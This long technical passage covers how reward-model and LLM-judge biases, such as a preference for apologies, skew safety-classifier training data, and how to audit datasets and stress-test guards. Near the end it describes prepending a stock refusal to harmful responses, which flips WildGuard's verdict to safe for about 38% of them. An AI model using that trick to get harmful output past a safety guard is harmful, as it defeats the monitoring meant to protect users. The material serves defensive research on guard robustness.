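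A reward model can bias the data even when every label is correct, if the developer generates several candidates for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *DynaCF* (2026) lists this use of reward models, under the names rejection sampling and reranking, alongside their use in RLHF. Suppose 20% of a model's safe answers and 20% of its harmful ones open with an apology. For the safe class, the developer generates four answers per prompt, and the reward model scores an apologetic one highest whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of the four opens with an apology is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so 59% of the selected safe answers open with an apology, compared with 20% of the harmful ones. If the two classes are equally large, 75% of the answers that open with an apology are safe.

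Real reward models don't score answers on length alone. Fein and colleagues ran a test with 64 candidates for each prompt and found that the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value. Keeping only the highest-scoring of 64 candidates can still turn a weak correlation into a visible difference in length between the classes, and a developer would have to measure that difference on the selected texts.

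When a company trains a chatbot with RLHF, the chatbot's style drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Verhoeven and colleagues cite reports of chatbots that write too much, agree with users too readily and format their answers heavily. These habits fit this explanation, although the reward model may not be the only cause. Feng and colleagues describe it as common practice to have such a chatbot write the safe examples and an unaligned model write the harmful ones. The style that the reward model favours then distinguishes the safe examples from the harmful ones, even though the reward model never scored any of the examples in the dataset.

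Careful human labelling would correct labelling errors caused by a threshold. It would not remove bias from selection or the generator's style, because that bias is in the texts and their labels are already correct.

### A judge that an apology can mislead

In a hypothetical example, a biased LLM judge labels 10,000 texts, half harmful and half safe. Half of each group opens with an apology, so apologies are unrelated to harm. The judge misses 10% of the harmful texts without an apology and 60% of those with one. It wrongly flags 5% of the safe texts, with or without an apology.

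| Texts | Number | Judge's label "harmful" | Judge's label "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no apology | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 |
| Harmful, with apology | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Safe | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 |

A perfect detector of harm agrees with the judge on 2,250 + 1,000 + 4,750 = 8,000 texts, so it scores 80%. A second classifier, identical except that it passes every harmful text that opens with an apology, agrees with the judge on 2,250 + 1,500 + 4,750 = 8,500 texts and scores 85%. Training on these labels favours the second classifier, and so does testing on labels from the same judge. A developer comparing the scores would therefore choose the second classifier, even though it misses half of all harmful texts.

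| Measure | Perfect detector | Passes apologetic harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy by the judge's labels | 80% | 85% |
| False-positive rate by the judge's labels | 27% | 4% |
| F1 by the judge's labels | 76% | 75% |

The perfect detector looks especially bad on false positives because it flags 1,750 harmful texts that the judge called safe. It scores slightly higher on F1 because F1 ignores safe texts that a classifier correctly passes, but a difference of one or two points would hardly alert anyone to the judge's errors.

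Accuracy on the judge's labels favours the faulty classifier only if the judge misses more than half of the apologetic harmful texts. Otherwise most of those texts are labelled correctly, and a classifier scores better by flagging them. A weaker bias can still do damage through the choice of threshold. Suppose the judge misses 25% of apologetic harmful texts instead of 60%. A classifier that has learned the judge's error rates exactly gives harmful texts a score of 0.90 without an apology and 0.75 with one, and gives safe texts 0.05. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.75 separates harmful texts from safe ones perfectly. But if the developer measures false positives with the judge's labels, the rate at such a threshold is 15.6%, because the judge labelled 875 of the flagged texts safe. To meet a limit of 5%, the developer raises the threshold above 0.75, which cuts the measured rate to 4.4%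 but lets every apologetic harmful text through. Measuring false positives on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, would avoid this mistake.

Comparing the judge's labels with human labels may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a developer has experts label a sample in which only 10% of the texts open with an apology. The judge from the first table would agree with the experts on 90% of that sample, which might seem good enough to let it label the rest. If half the texts in the rest open with an apology, as might happen when a safety-trained chatbot writes them, agreement drops to 80%, and three quarters of the judge's errors are harmful texts that open with an apology and that it labeled safe.

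### How much apologies sway real judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models from five families as safety judges. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content. Various models answered the prompts, producing 2,303 pairs of responses, and three people compared the safety of the two responses in each pair. The models were current in 2024, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in the newest judges.

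In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that differed only in an irrelevant feature, such as an apology at the start. The correct verdict is a tie, because the rest of the response is unchanged, whether or not it is harmful. The researchers subtracted the share of verdicts for the original from the share for the altered copy. In a more realistic test, they took pairs of responses from two models, added the feature to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the two responses.

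| Judge | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, real pairs | Position, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
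| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The figures are percentage points. A positive number means the judge favoured the apology or the response that came first. The paper's summary reports a largest apology effect of 98%.

The two apology columns differ so much because one compares responses that are otherwise the same, and the other compares responses that differ in content. In the first case, even the slightest preference for apologies decides every comparison. In the second, an apology only matters if the judge would have found the responses about equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo's 97-point shift therefore reflects how consistent its preference is, while its 15-point shift measures how much that preference matters in practice. The gap between 10% and 60% in the worked example is much wider than any shift on real pairs, although a rate of missed harm and a change in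 win rate are not directly comparable.

Other features mattered less. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge, although judges are commonly believed to reward length. Invented citations either made no difference or counted against a response. A closing offer to help with something else had almost no effect on real pairs.

Agreement with people poorly predicted which judges would resist these features. The judges matched the majority of annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. In three of the five families, the larger model agreed with people more often than the smaller one, but larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe responses in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for one.

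A judge might also favour its own writing, which would matter for the refusals that Gemma wrote for Aegis 2.0 and may have helped to label. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the best direct test, found no sign of this, though on a different task. Four models decided whether to accept corrections to a draft that the researchers had verified as improvements. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the corrections to those same drafts. Self-preference would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference of −5.1 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

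### Juries of judges

If judges have different biases, a majority vote can cancel some of them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested one jury with the larger model from each family, one with the smaller model from each family, and one with three judges (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) that they picked for their accuracy, robustness and opposing biases. The picked jury was the most robust and much less sensitive than most single judges, but it still reacted to apologies and to position. All three juries agreed with people nearly as well as the best single judge did, or better.

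The table suggests why the chosen jury did not remove the problem. On near-identical pairs, two of its three members strongly favour apologies and the third is neutral, so the majority can still choose the apology. As the researchers intended, Claude 3 Sonnet favours the second response and Llama 3 70B favours the first, but Command R Plus also favours the first on real pairs.

A majority vote among judges with the same bias can make the labels more accurate overall but also favor a biased classifier more strongly. Suppose three judges all behave like the one in the worked example and err independently of each other. The majority misses only 2.8% of the harmful texts without an apology, down from 10%, and wrongly flags 0.7% of safe texts, down from 5%. For harmful texts with an apology, where each judge is wrong more often than right, the miss rate rises from 60% to 65%. Because the vote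 mostly removes errors unrelated to the apology, the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 83%, but the classifier that passes every apologetic harmful text now agrees with 90% of them, 7 points more than the perfect detector, compared with a gap of 5 points for a single judge.

### Judges on unfamiliar styles and policies

The pairwise tests compare the safety of two responses, whereas dataset labels usually apply to a single response. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in single-response labels from several commonly used safety judges. Changing only the style of the responses raised a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset, meaning that up to 24 more of every 100 harmful responses were labeled "safe". If these styles come from different generating models, a judge with this weakness would label one model's harmful answers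 more leniently than another's, and the source would again predict the label.

If developers turn examples into ciphers or jailbreaks before a judge labels them, the judge has to label text even less like ordinary answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) considers three ways such text can differ from what researchers used to validate the judge: the attack, the model under attack, and the kind of request. Using 6,642 human-verified labels, it reports that these changes in combination often brought judges close to random guessing. Many attacks also appeared more successful than they were because the judge called harmless output harmful. In a training set, such errors would attach the label "harmful" to the garbled or evasive style that an attack produces.

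Some errors come from the judge's own standard of safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general and specialised judges new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. If someone changes a written policy and asks a judge to relabel the data, many labels may therefore still follow the old policy wherever the new one conflicts with the judge's standard.

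### Why random errors do less damage

The judge in the worked example gets 20% of the labels wrong. If careless annotators had instead flipped 20% of the labels at random, the perfect detector would still score 80%. The classifier that passes apologetic harmful texts would score 65%, because it would agree with 80% of the labels in three quarters of the data but with only 20% among the apologetic harmful texts that make up the rest. The perfect detector would therefore lead by 15 points, whereas it trails by 5 under the judge's labels, although the number of wrong labels is the same.

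*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tests the effect of random label errors on LeanGuard, a small safety classifier with 395 million parameters, trained on 127,465 labelled conversations. Na flipped a share of the training labels at random, retrained the classifier and measured its average F1 on public test sets for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Na repeated the test with T5, a smaller model of a different design.

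| Training labels flipped at random | LeanGuard, F1 | T5, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, LeanGuard lost only 1.5 points and T5 lost 3.0, so some models tolerate random errors better than others. LeanGuard's figures come from a single training run at each noise level, and the original labels presumably already contained some errors. Na did not test errors that follow a feature of the text, such as an apology, so the results give no reason to expect a guard to perform as well when it is trained on labels from a biased judge with the same error rate.

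LLM judges make random errors and also have consistent biases. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran GPT-4 Turbo twice on the same pairs, 5.7% of its verdicts changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so win rates moved by only 0.5 points. Adding an apology moved win rates by 15 points. A developer who checks a judge by running it again would see the random errors but miss the bias, because the bias is the same in every run.

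### The missing experiment

None of these studies traces a reward model's bias through a dataset and into a deployed safety classifier. Fein et al. and Verhoeven et al. measured reward models, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured judges, and Na changed a guard's labels only at random. Because a guard learns from its training labels, it could pick up such a bias, but how often this happens and how much harmful content then gets through are unknown.

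WildGuard would be a good place to test whether a judge's preference for apologies affects a classifier, since GPT-4 labelled its training responses and GPT-4 Turbo favoured apologies more than any other judge in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. This doesn't show that WildGuard's labels are biased, because the judges in that study compared two responses, while GPT-4 judged one at a time under the prompt that Rao and colleagues give. That prompt skips the question of harm for refusals, so if GPT-4 mistook an apologetic but compliant answer for a refusal, the answer would never be labelled harmful. Researchers could test whether this affected WildGuard by having people relabel the same responses, training a second copy on the new labels, and comparing how often the two copies miss harmful answers that open with an apology.

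## Auditing the data before training

A developer can look for spurious correlations in generated data before training a classifier on it. The developer has to count how often features occur with each label, because a pattern such as "safe prompts tend to be questions" only appears across thousands of examples, and each one may look fine when read alone. To do this, the developer records where every example came from, compares each recorded attribute with the label, searches the text for features nobody recorded, and ranks the findings for later tests on the trained classifier.

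### A provenance table

A provenance table has one row per example and one column for every choice that went into making it. The WildGuard paper documents separate procedures for the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts and the responses in WildGuardMix, so a developer could fill in most of these columns for that dataset:

| Column | Values in WildGuardMix |
|---|---|
| Writer of the prompt | GPT-4, a human annotator, a real user |
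| Prompt template | Harmful direct request, harmless direct request |
| Rewriting | None, jailbreak with two to seven tactics |
| Writer of the response | One of eight models, GPT-4 |
| Instruction to that writer | Comply, refuse |
| Labelling model for responses | GPT-4 |
| Filtering | Kept its intended category, recategorised |

Other useful columns are the exact version of each model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the batch. A batch column takes almost no effort to add, and the hidden condition in Verhoeven and colleagues' study seems to have been a wave of recruitment.

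If nobody kept the information, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets unrelated to safety, marks undocumented label origins and test sets whose independence from the training set cannot be checked. It also distinguishes between labels that come from a dataset's original task and labels that only record a circumstance, such as the season or the recording device.

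The table should also show which examples come from the same original. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) audits AgentHarm-Traj, a dataset of 731 steps taken by AI agents (language models that act through software tools). The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each, and the 125 harmless ones average 1.65. As a result, 72% of the steps are unsafe, but only 37% of the interactions are harmful. Pipelines that paraphrase and translate each prompt many times can distort counts in the same way.

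### Comparing each attribute with the label

For each value of each attribute, the developer counts the harmful and harmless examples. If the attribute carries no information about the label, the harmful share is the same for every value. Among the direct prompts without a response in WildGuardMix, most written by GPT-4 are harmful, while most written by human annotators are harmless. Guessing "harmful" every time would be correct for 55% of these prompts, while guessing from the writer alone would be correct for 77%.

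A guard can use this link only if the text reveals who wrote it. To test this, the developer can train a classifier to tell GPT-4's prompts from the annotators' among the harmful prompts alone, then among the harmless ones alone. The classes are kept separate because a classifier given both could identify the writer 77% of the time just by detecting harm. This check isn't possible in AgentHarm-Traj because the subset that a step came from determines all 731 labels, as with models A and B.

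Wrong labels can make an attribute look more balanced in such a table than it is. WildGuardMix labels almost equal numbers of its jailbreak-style prompts harmful and harmless. But when people relabelled prompts from the dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they agreed with only 72.5% of the labels. They changed 15.2% of the labels from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common for jailbreak-style prompts (18.7%) than for direct ones (7.0%). If the training prompts have similar errors, the jailbreak-style prompts may be less evenly split between harmful and harmless than the counts suggest. A developer can check this by having people relabel a sample and testing whether each attribute correlates with the label errors as well as with the labels.

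### Finding words that predict the label

Some features have no column in the table, so the developer has to search for them in the text. The simplest search goes through the vocabulary and scores each word w by its association with a label y. Tasawong and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y|w) / p(y)].

The logarithm measures how much more common the label is among texts with the word than among all texts, and p(w, y) is the share of texts with both the word and the label. Suppose a word occurs in 2,000 of 10,000 prompts, 1,800 of those 2,000 are safe, and half of all prompts are safe. Then p(w, y) is 0.18, p(y|w) is 0.9 and p(y) is 0.5, so the LMI is 0.18 × log 1.8, or about 0.106 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

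The logarithm alone is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). Ranking by PMI puts words that occur a handful of times at the top, because chance alone can give a rare word a perfect record. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test instead. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences has the label, the test computes

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

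where p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, here 0.5. The three measures rank words differently:

| Prompts with the word | Share safe | PMI | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0.693 | 0.001 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 0.588 | 0.106 | 35.8 |
| 8,000 | 55% | 0.095 | 0.042 | 8.9 |

Testing thousands of words produces false positives, so Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in their vocabulary. That raises the threshold to a z-score of about 5, which the word with 20 occurrences does not reach. The very common word passes easily, although PMI ranks it last.

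Such mild associations can still influence a classifier. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained language-inference model single words as input and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 2 points in a model trained on a far smaller dataset. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are unnatural inputs, so these figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

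Collecting more data makes the association easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as one who writes texts without bias, then discards a share r of those in which the word has the "wrong" label. The word's remaining occurrences have the favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r), however many texts the writer produces. A writer who discarded eight of every nine harmful prompts containing a word would produce the 90% in the example. The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is false if one template produced thousands of them. For generated data, the z-scores are therefore better for ranking words than for deciding which associations are real.

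### The words in WildGuard's training data

Tasawong and colleagues computed LMI for WildGuard's training prompts. They found the question mark and question words on the safe side, and "Write", "Generate" and "Create" on the harmful side, along with ordinary words such as "the", "of" and "to". They then took the 100 words most strongly associated with each label and measured what share of a prompt's words came from each list. In safe prompts, 33.0% of the words were safe-associated and 16.5% were harm-associated. In harmful prompts, the shares were 9.6% and 34.4%.

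They then measured the same shares in six public benchmarks and tested WildGuard on those benchmarks. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Safe prompts in | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
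| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |

In five of the six benchmarks, safe prompts contain more harm-associated words than safe-associated ones, whereas the training data has the opposite pattern. WildGuard was most precise on XSTest, the one benchmark that resembles its training data in this respect. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the shift in keywords causes wrongful rejections.

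The benchmarks alone are weak evidence for that. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains and how hard its safe prompts are, and for ORBench the team used only the hard subset of safe prompts. JailbreakBench has the largest shift but only the third-highest of the six numbers in the last column. XSTest also provides evidence against a pure keyword rule. In its harmful prompts, 36.2% of the words are safe-associated and only 13.5% are harm-associated, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of those prompts.

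In a more direct experiment, the team gave the guard meaningless prompts made of 1 to 100 words from the harm-associated list and counted how often it rejected them. For comparison, they did the same with random words from the model's vocabulary. Wrongful rejections generally rose with the number of harm-associated words, both for WildGuard and for NemoGuard, a guard trained on Aegis 2.0. The random words had no such effect. These guards react to the harm-associated words even when the prompt contains no request. Real prompts don't look like these lists, so the result doesn't show how often the words change a guard's decision in practice. The study tested only the classification of prompts, not responses.

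### Predicting the label from part of the input

Word counts consider one word at a time. A partial-input baseline can use many features together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
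3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

The method became well known through natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Zhang and Pavlick used. In this task, the label should be hard to predict from the second sentence (the hypothesis) without the first (the premise). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, where crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

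Gururangan and colleagues traced some of the clues to the instructions for SNLI's workers, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis. The words "animal" and "outdoors" were among those most strongly associated with that label. Workers also tended to write contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "nobody".

Model-generated datasets can contain stronger clues to the label than human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models nearly the same instructions as the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the generated datasets and 72% on SNLI. Ten well-chosen words were enough to score above 60% on each generated dataset, but on SNLI, ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label. In Mistral's data,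 99% of the hypotheses containing the capitalised word "There" were entailed, possibly because the model copied the example in the prompt. The generated datasets also shared many clues, since a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on another model's than on the human ones.

These outputs were unfiltered, whereas most published datasets go through some quality control. The result also looks different from Zhang and Pavlick's, whose generator barely strengthened the link between word overlap and the label. But their generator had learned from real examples of the task, and they studied overlap between two sentences, not words in one sentence that reveal the label.

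For safety data, a developer could try to predict the label from the provenance table alone, from the first few words of the prompt, or from the response without its prompt. The first two should do little better than chance. A high score is expected from the response alone, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the question was. A better test in that case is to predict the label only from features of the response that cannot contain harm, such as its length.

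Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, ran such a test on three datasets. For BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have human labels, the test compared safe and harmful responses to the same prompts. For Aegis 2.0, it used only responses labelled by the jury of models.

| Information used | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a stock refusal | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
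| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve surface features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Numerical representation of the full text | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

The figures are AUCs, and the ranges in the last row cover four ways of representing the text. Surface features carry some information, but much less than the full text. Stock refusals are nearly useless as a predictor here because they open at most 5.1% of the safe test responses. The refusal shortcut that Feng, Zang and colleagues describe is therefore not present in all safety datasets. The Aegis figure may not cover the refusals that Gemma wrote, since Kadadekar left out responses whose labels came from other sources.

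Kadadekar also tried to predict a response's label from the prompt alone. This worked well on full datasets but performed near chance when each prompt had both safe and harmful responses. In the full datasets, some prompts mostly draw harmful responses, so a classifier can score well by recognising those prompts without judging the response.

### Reading a score above chance

The right baseline depends on the measure. In AgentHarm-Traj, a rule that calls every step unsafe has a high F1 of 0.836, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe steps, is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUC and balanced accuracy are safer for an audit because a lopsided dataset does not raise them.

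The result of an audit also depends on how the developer splits the data. In a related dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger predicted each step's label from the name of the tool the agent used. This rule's F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same domains and 0.495 when a whole domain was missing from training. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain, so the rule had mostly memorised which tools were unsafe in each domain.

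Even on a sound split, a high score from a partial-input baseline shows only that a clue exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about such baselines in general, and AgentHarm-Traj provides an example. In 16 cases, the same tool call with the same inputs appears with both labels in different contexts. TS-Guard, a guard model, scored the unsafe versions higher on average in 11 of these cases and the same as the safe versions in the other five. A rule based only on the tool call would have scored both versions the same in all 16, so TS-Guard must also have used something else.

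### Should any single word predict harm?

An audit of a large dataset turns up hundreds of predictive words, and researchers disagree about which of them are spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that all of them are spurious in a language-understanding task. For example, the word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature, and argue that training and test data should meet this condition. Otherwise a model can succeed by learning how often people use certain words, without learning how words combine.

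Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats two kinds of correlation alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Both words are informative, because their presence changes the label's probability. But the label is invariant only to "pizza". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. On Eisenstein's account, a correlation is spurious in the causal sense when the feature is informative but the label is invariant to it. Such correlations are also the most likely to fail elsewhere, since reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

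Eisenstein also shows how hard Gardner and colleagues' condition is to meet. In a toy language whose sentences consist of a food, "is" or "isn't", and an adjective, three balances must hold at once to keep any single part from predicting the label, and a richer grammar would require more.

The two sides have partly different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps a system classify reviews accurately, but object to treating this as evidence that the system understands language. A guard is meant to classify accurately, which favours Eisenstein's criterion. But attackers choose their own wording, so a guard that relies on one informative word is fragile even when that word is really connected with harm.

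Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, assess a feature, such as a word, by how likely the label is to change if someone removes it (its probability of necessity) and how likely it is to produce the label if someone adds it (its probability of sufficiency). A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge the label but cannot judge from it alone.

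In safety data, the question mark is like the director's name, since rephrasing a dangerous question as a command leaves it dangerous. A pathogen's name is more like "not", because replacing it with "baker's yeast" can make a dangerous request harmless, but adding it to a history question does not make the question dangerous.

This difference determines how the developer later tests the classifier. If a feature is irrelevant, the developer changes it and expects the same verdict. If it is necessary, the developer keeps it and varies its context, so the result depends on which contexts they choose. For example, Joshi and colleagues tested one model on non-entailed sentence pairs with high word overlap and found 56.2% accuracy on one collection and 93.6% on another.

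### Ranking the findings

No published study establishes the best order for testing the findings. Ranking them by LMI is a reasonable start because it measures how much of the dataset a feature affects. Features should move up the list if they leave the label unchanged or if real users or attackers are unlikely to share them with the generating model. Question form in WildGuardMix therefore belongs near the top, as does GPT-4's phrasing in direct prompts if the check within each class shows that a classifier can recognise it. A difference in sampling method can wait because Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly detect it.

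Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat such an audit as the lowest of three levels of evidence. The second is a correlation between the feature and a guard's verdicts, and the third is a change in those verdicts when someone edits only that feature. A finding at one level justifies running the next test but does not replace it.

### Features nobody names and combinations nobody checks

Provenance tables miss anything their designer didn't think to record, and word lists can miss differences between classes in tone, level of detail or the order of an argument. To search more widely, auditors can ask a language model to describe how two sets of texts differ, or use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites one such feature that predicted whether a person or an AI had written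 a text, but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Comparing a dataset with others can also reveal its peculiarities, but *UNMASK* (2026) warns that this fails when all the datasets share the pattern, as they may if they were produced in the same way. Safety datasets that rely on GPT-4 for their prompts and labels may share patterns for this reason.

Combinations can escape a search even when every feature has a name. Suppose two models and two templates produce equal numbers of examples in these four cells:

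| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Harmful | Harmless |
| Model B | Harmless | Harmful |

Half of the examples from each model are harmful, as are half of those from each template, so neither attribute alone predicts the label and each has an LMI of zero, but together they predict it perfectly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built a version of SNLI on this principle, with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A model could infer every label from the code words, but only if it received both sentences.

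They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which gives a human reader almost no information, raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier could now solve 15% of the examples that had seemed free of clues. A score near chance therefore rules out clues only in the part of the input that the developer tested.

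Checking pairs of attributes is practical for a provenance table, since ten columns make only 45 pairs. A vocabulary of 28,000 words makes about 392 million pairs, most too rare to test. A strong classifier trained on the full text could learn such combinations without anyone listing them, but it would also learn to recognise harm, and its accuracy on the same data would not show how much it relied on each.

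## Testing the classifier with controlled edits

An audit of the training data can show that refusals are almost always labeled "safe", but not whether a classifier trained on that data relies on refusals. To find out, a tester can make controlled edits and compare the classifier's predictions before and after each edit.

Some edits don't change the correct label. Instructions for making a bomb are just as harmful with an apology in front of them, so a classifier should flag both versions. Other edits do change the label. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb makes the question harmless, so the classifier should allow it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may change its verdict because of the apology, or keep flagging the question about bread.

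### Flip rates and their controls

Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier flags text x and 0 if it passes it, and let T(x) be the edited text. Over n texts, the flip rate is

F(T) = (1/n) Σ 1[g(T(xᵢ)) ≠ g(xᵢ)],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, every flip means that the classifier was wrong exactly once, either before the edit or after it.

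An attacker cares only about flips from "harmful" to "safe". Testers can count these separately over the n_H harmful texts:

M(T) = (1/n_H) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = 1 and g(T(xᵢ)) = 0].

M cannot exceed the guard's recall, the share of harmful texts it flags without any edit. A guard that flags few harmful texts therefore has a low M, and can look robust for that reason alone.

A high M doesn't prove that the suspected feature is responsible, because some texts score just above the guard's threshold and almost any added sentence could push them below it. The tester therefore also inserts an irrelevant sentence in the same place and measures M(C) for this control edit. In Feng and colleagues' refusal study, inserted refusals flipped the verdict of one guard, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, on 5.6% of harmful responses, and irrelevant sentences flipped it on 5.3%. The difference is about one of the 282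 responses in the test, so the result is little evidence that this guard uses refusals as a shortcut.

The share of texts that flip with the refusal but not with the control lies between M(T) − M(C) and M(T), depending on how many texts flip under both edits. If the tester tries several refusals on each text and counts a flip whenever any of them flips it, the control needs the same number of tries, because every extra try is another chance to flip a borderline text.

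Guards built on LLMs can also give different verdicts on the same text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as a guard on 64 steps taken by AI agents, and called it three times on each version of each step. When they compared single calls, their edits appeared to flip 6% to 7% of the verdicts, but two calls on identical input disagreed just as often. For such guards, they compare the average share of calls that flag the original and edited versions. They also alternate calls between the two versions, so that a gradual change in the service doesn't look like an effect of the edit.

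### Refusals inserted into harmful answers

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards treat a refusal as proof that a response is safe. They first counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
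|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". A classifier that looked only for refusals and flagged every response without one would agree with 89% of the WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels. It would judge ordinary refusals correctly but miss a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions.

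The team built such responses from the 282 harmful ones in WildGuardMix's test set. They inserted one of three stock refusals, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and left the rest of the response unchanged. The three control sentences included "The capital of France is Paris". A response counted as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to safe. The table shows the share of all 282 responses that flipped when the sentences were inserted at the start.

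| Guard | Training data | Caught without an edit | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
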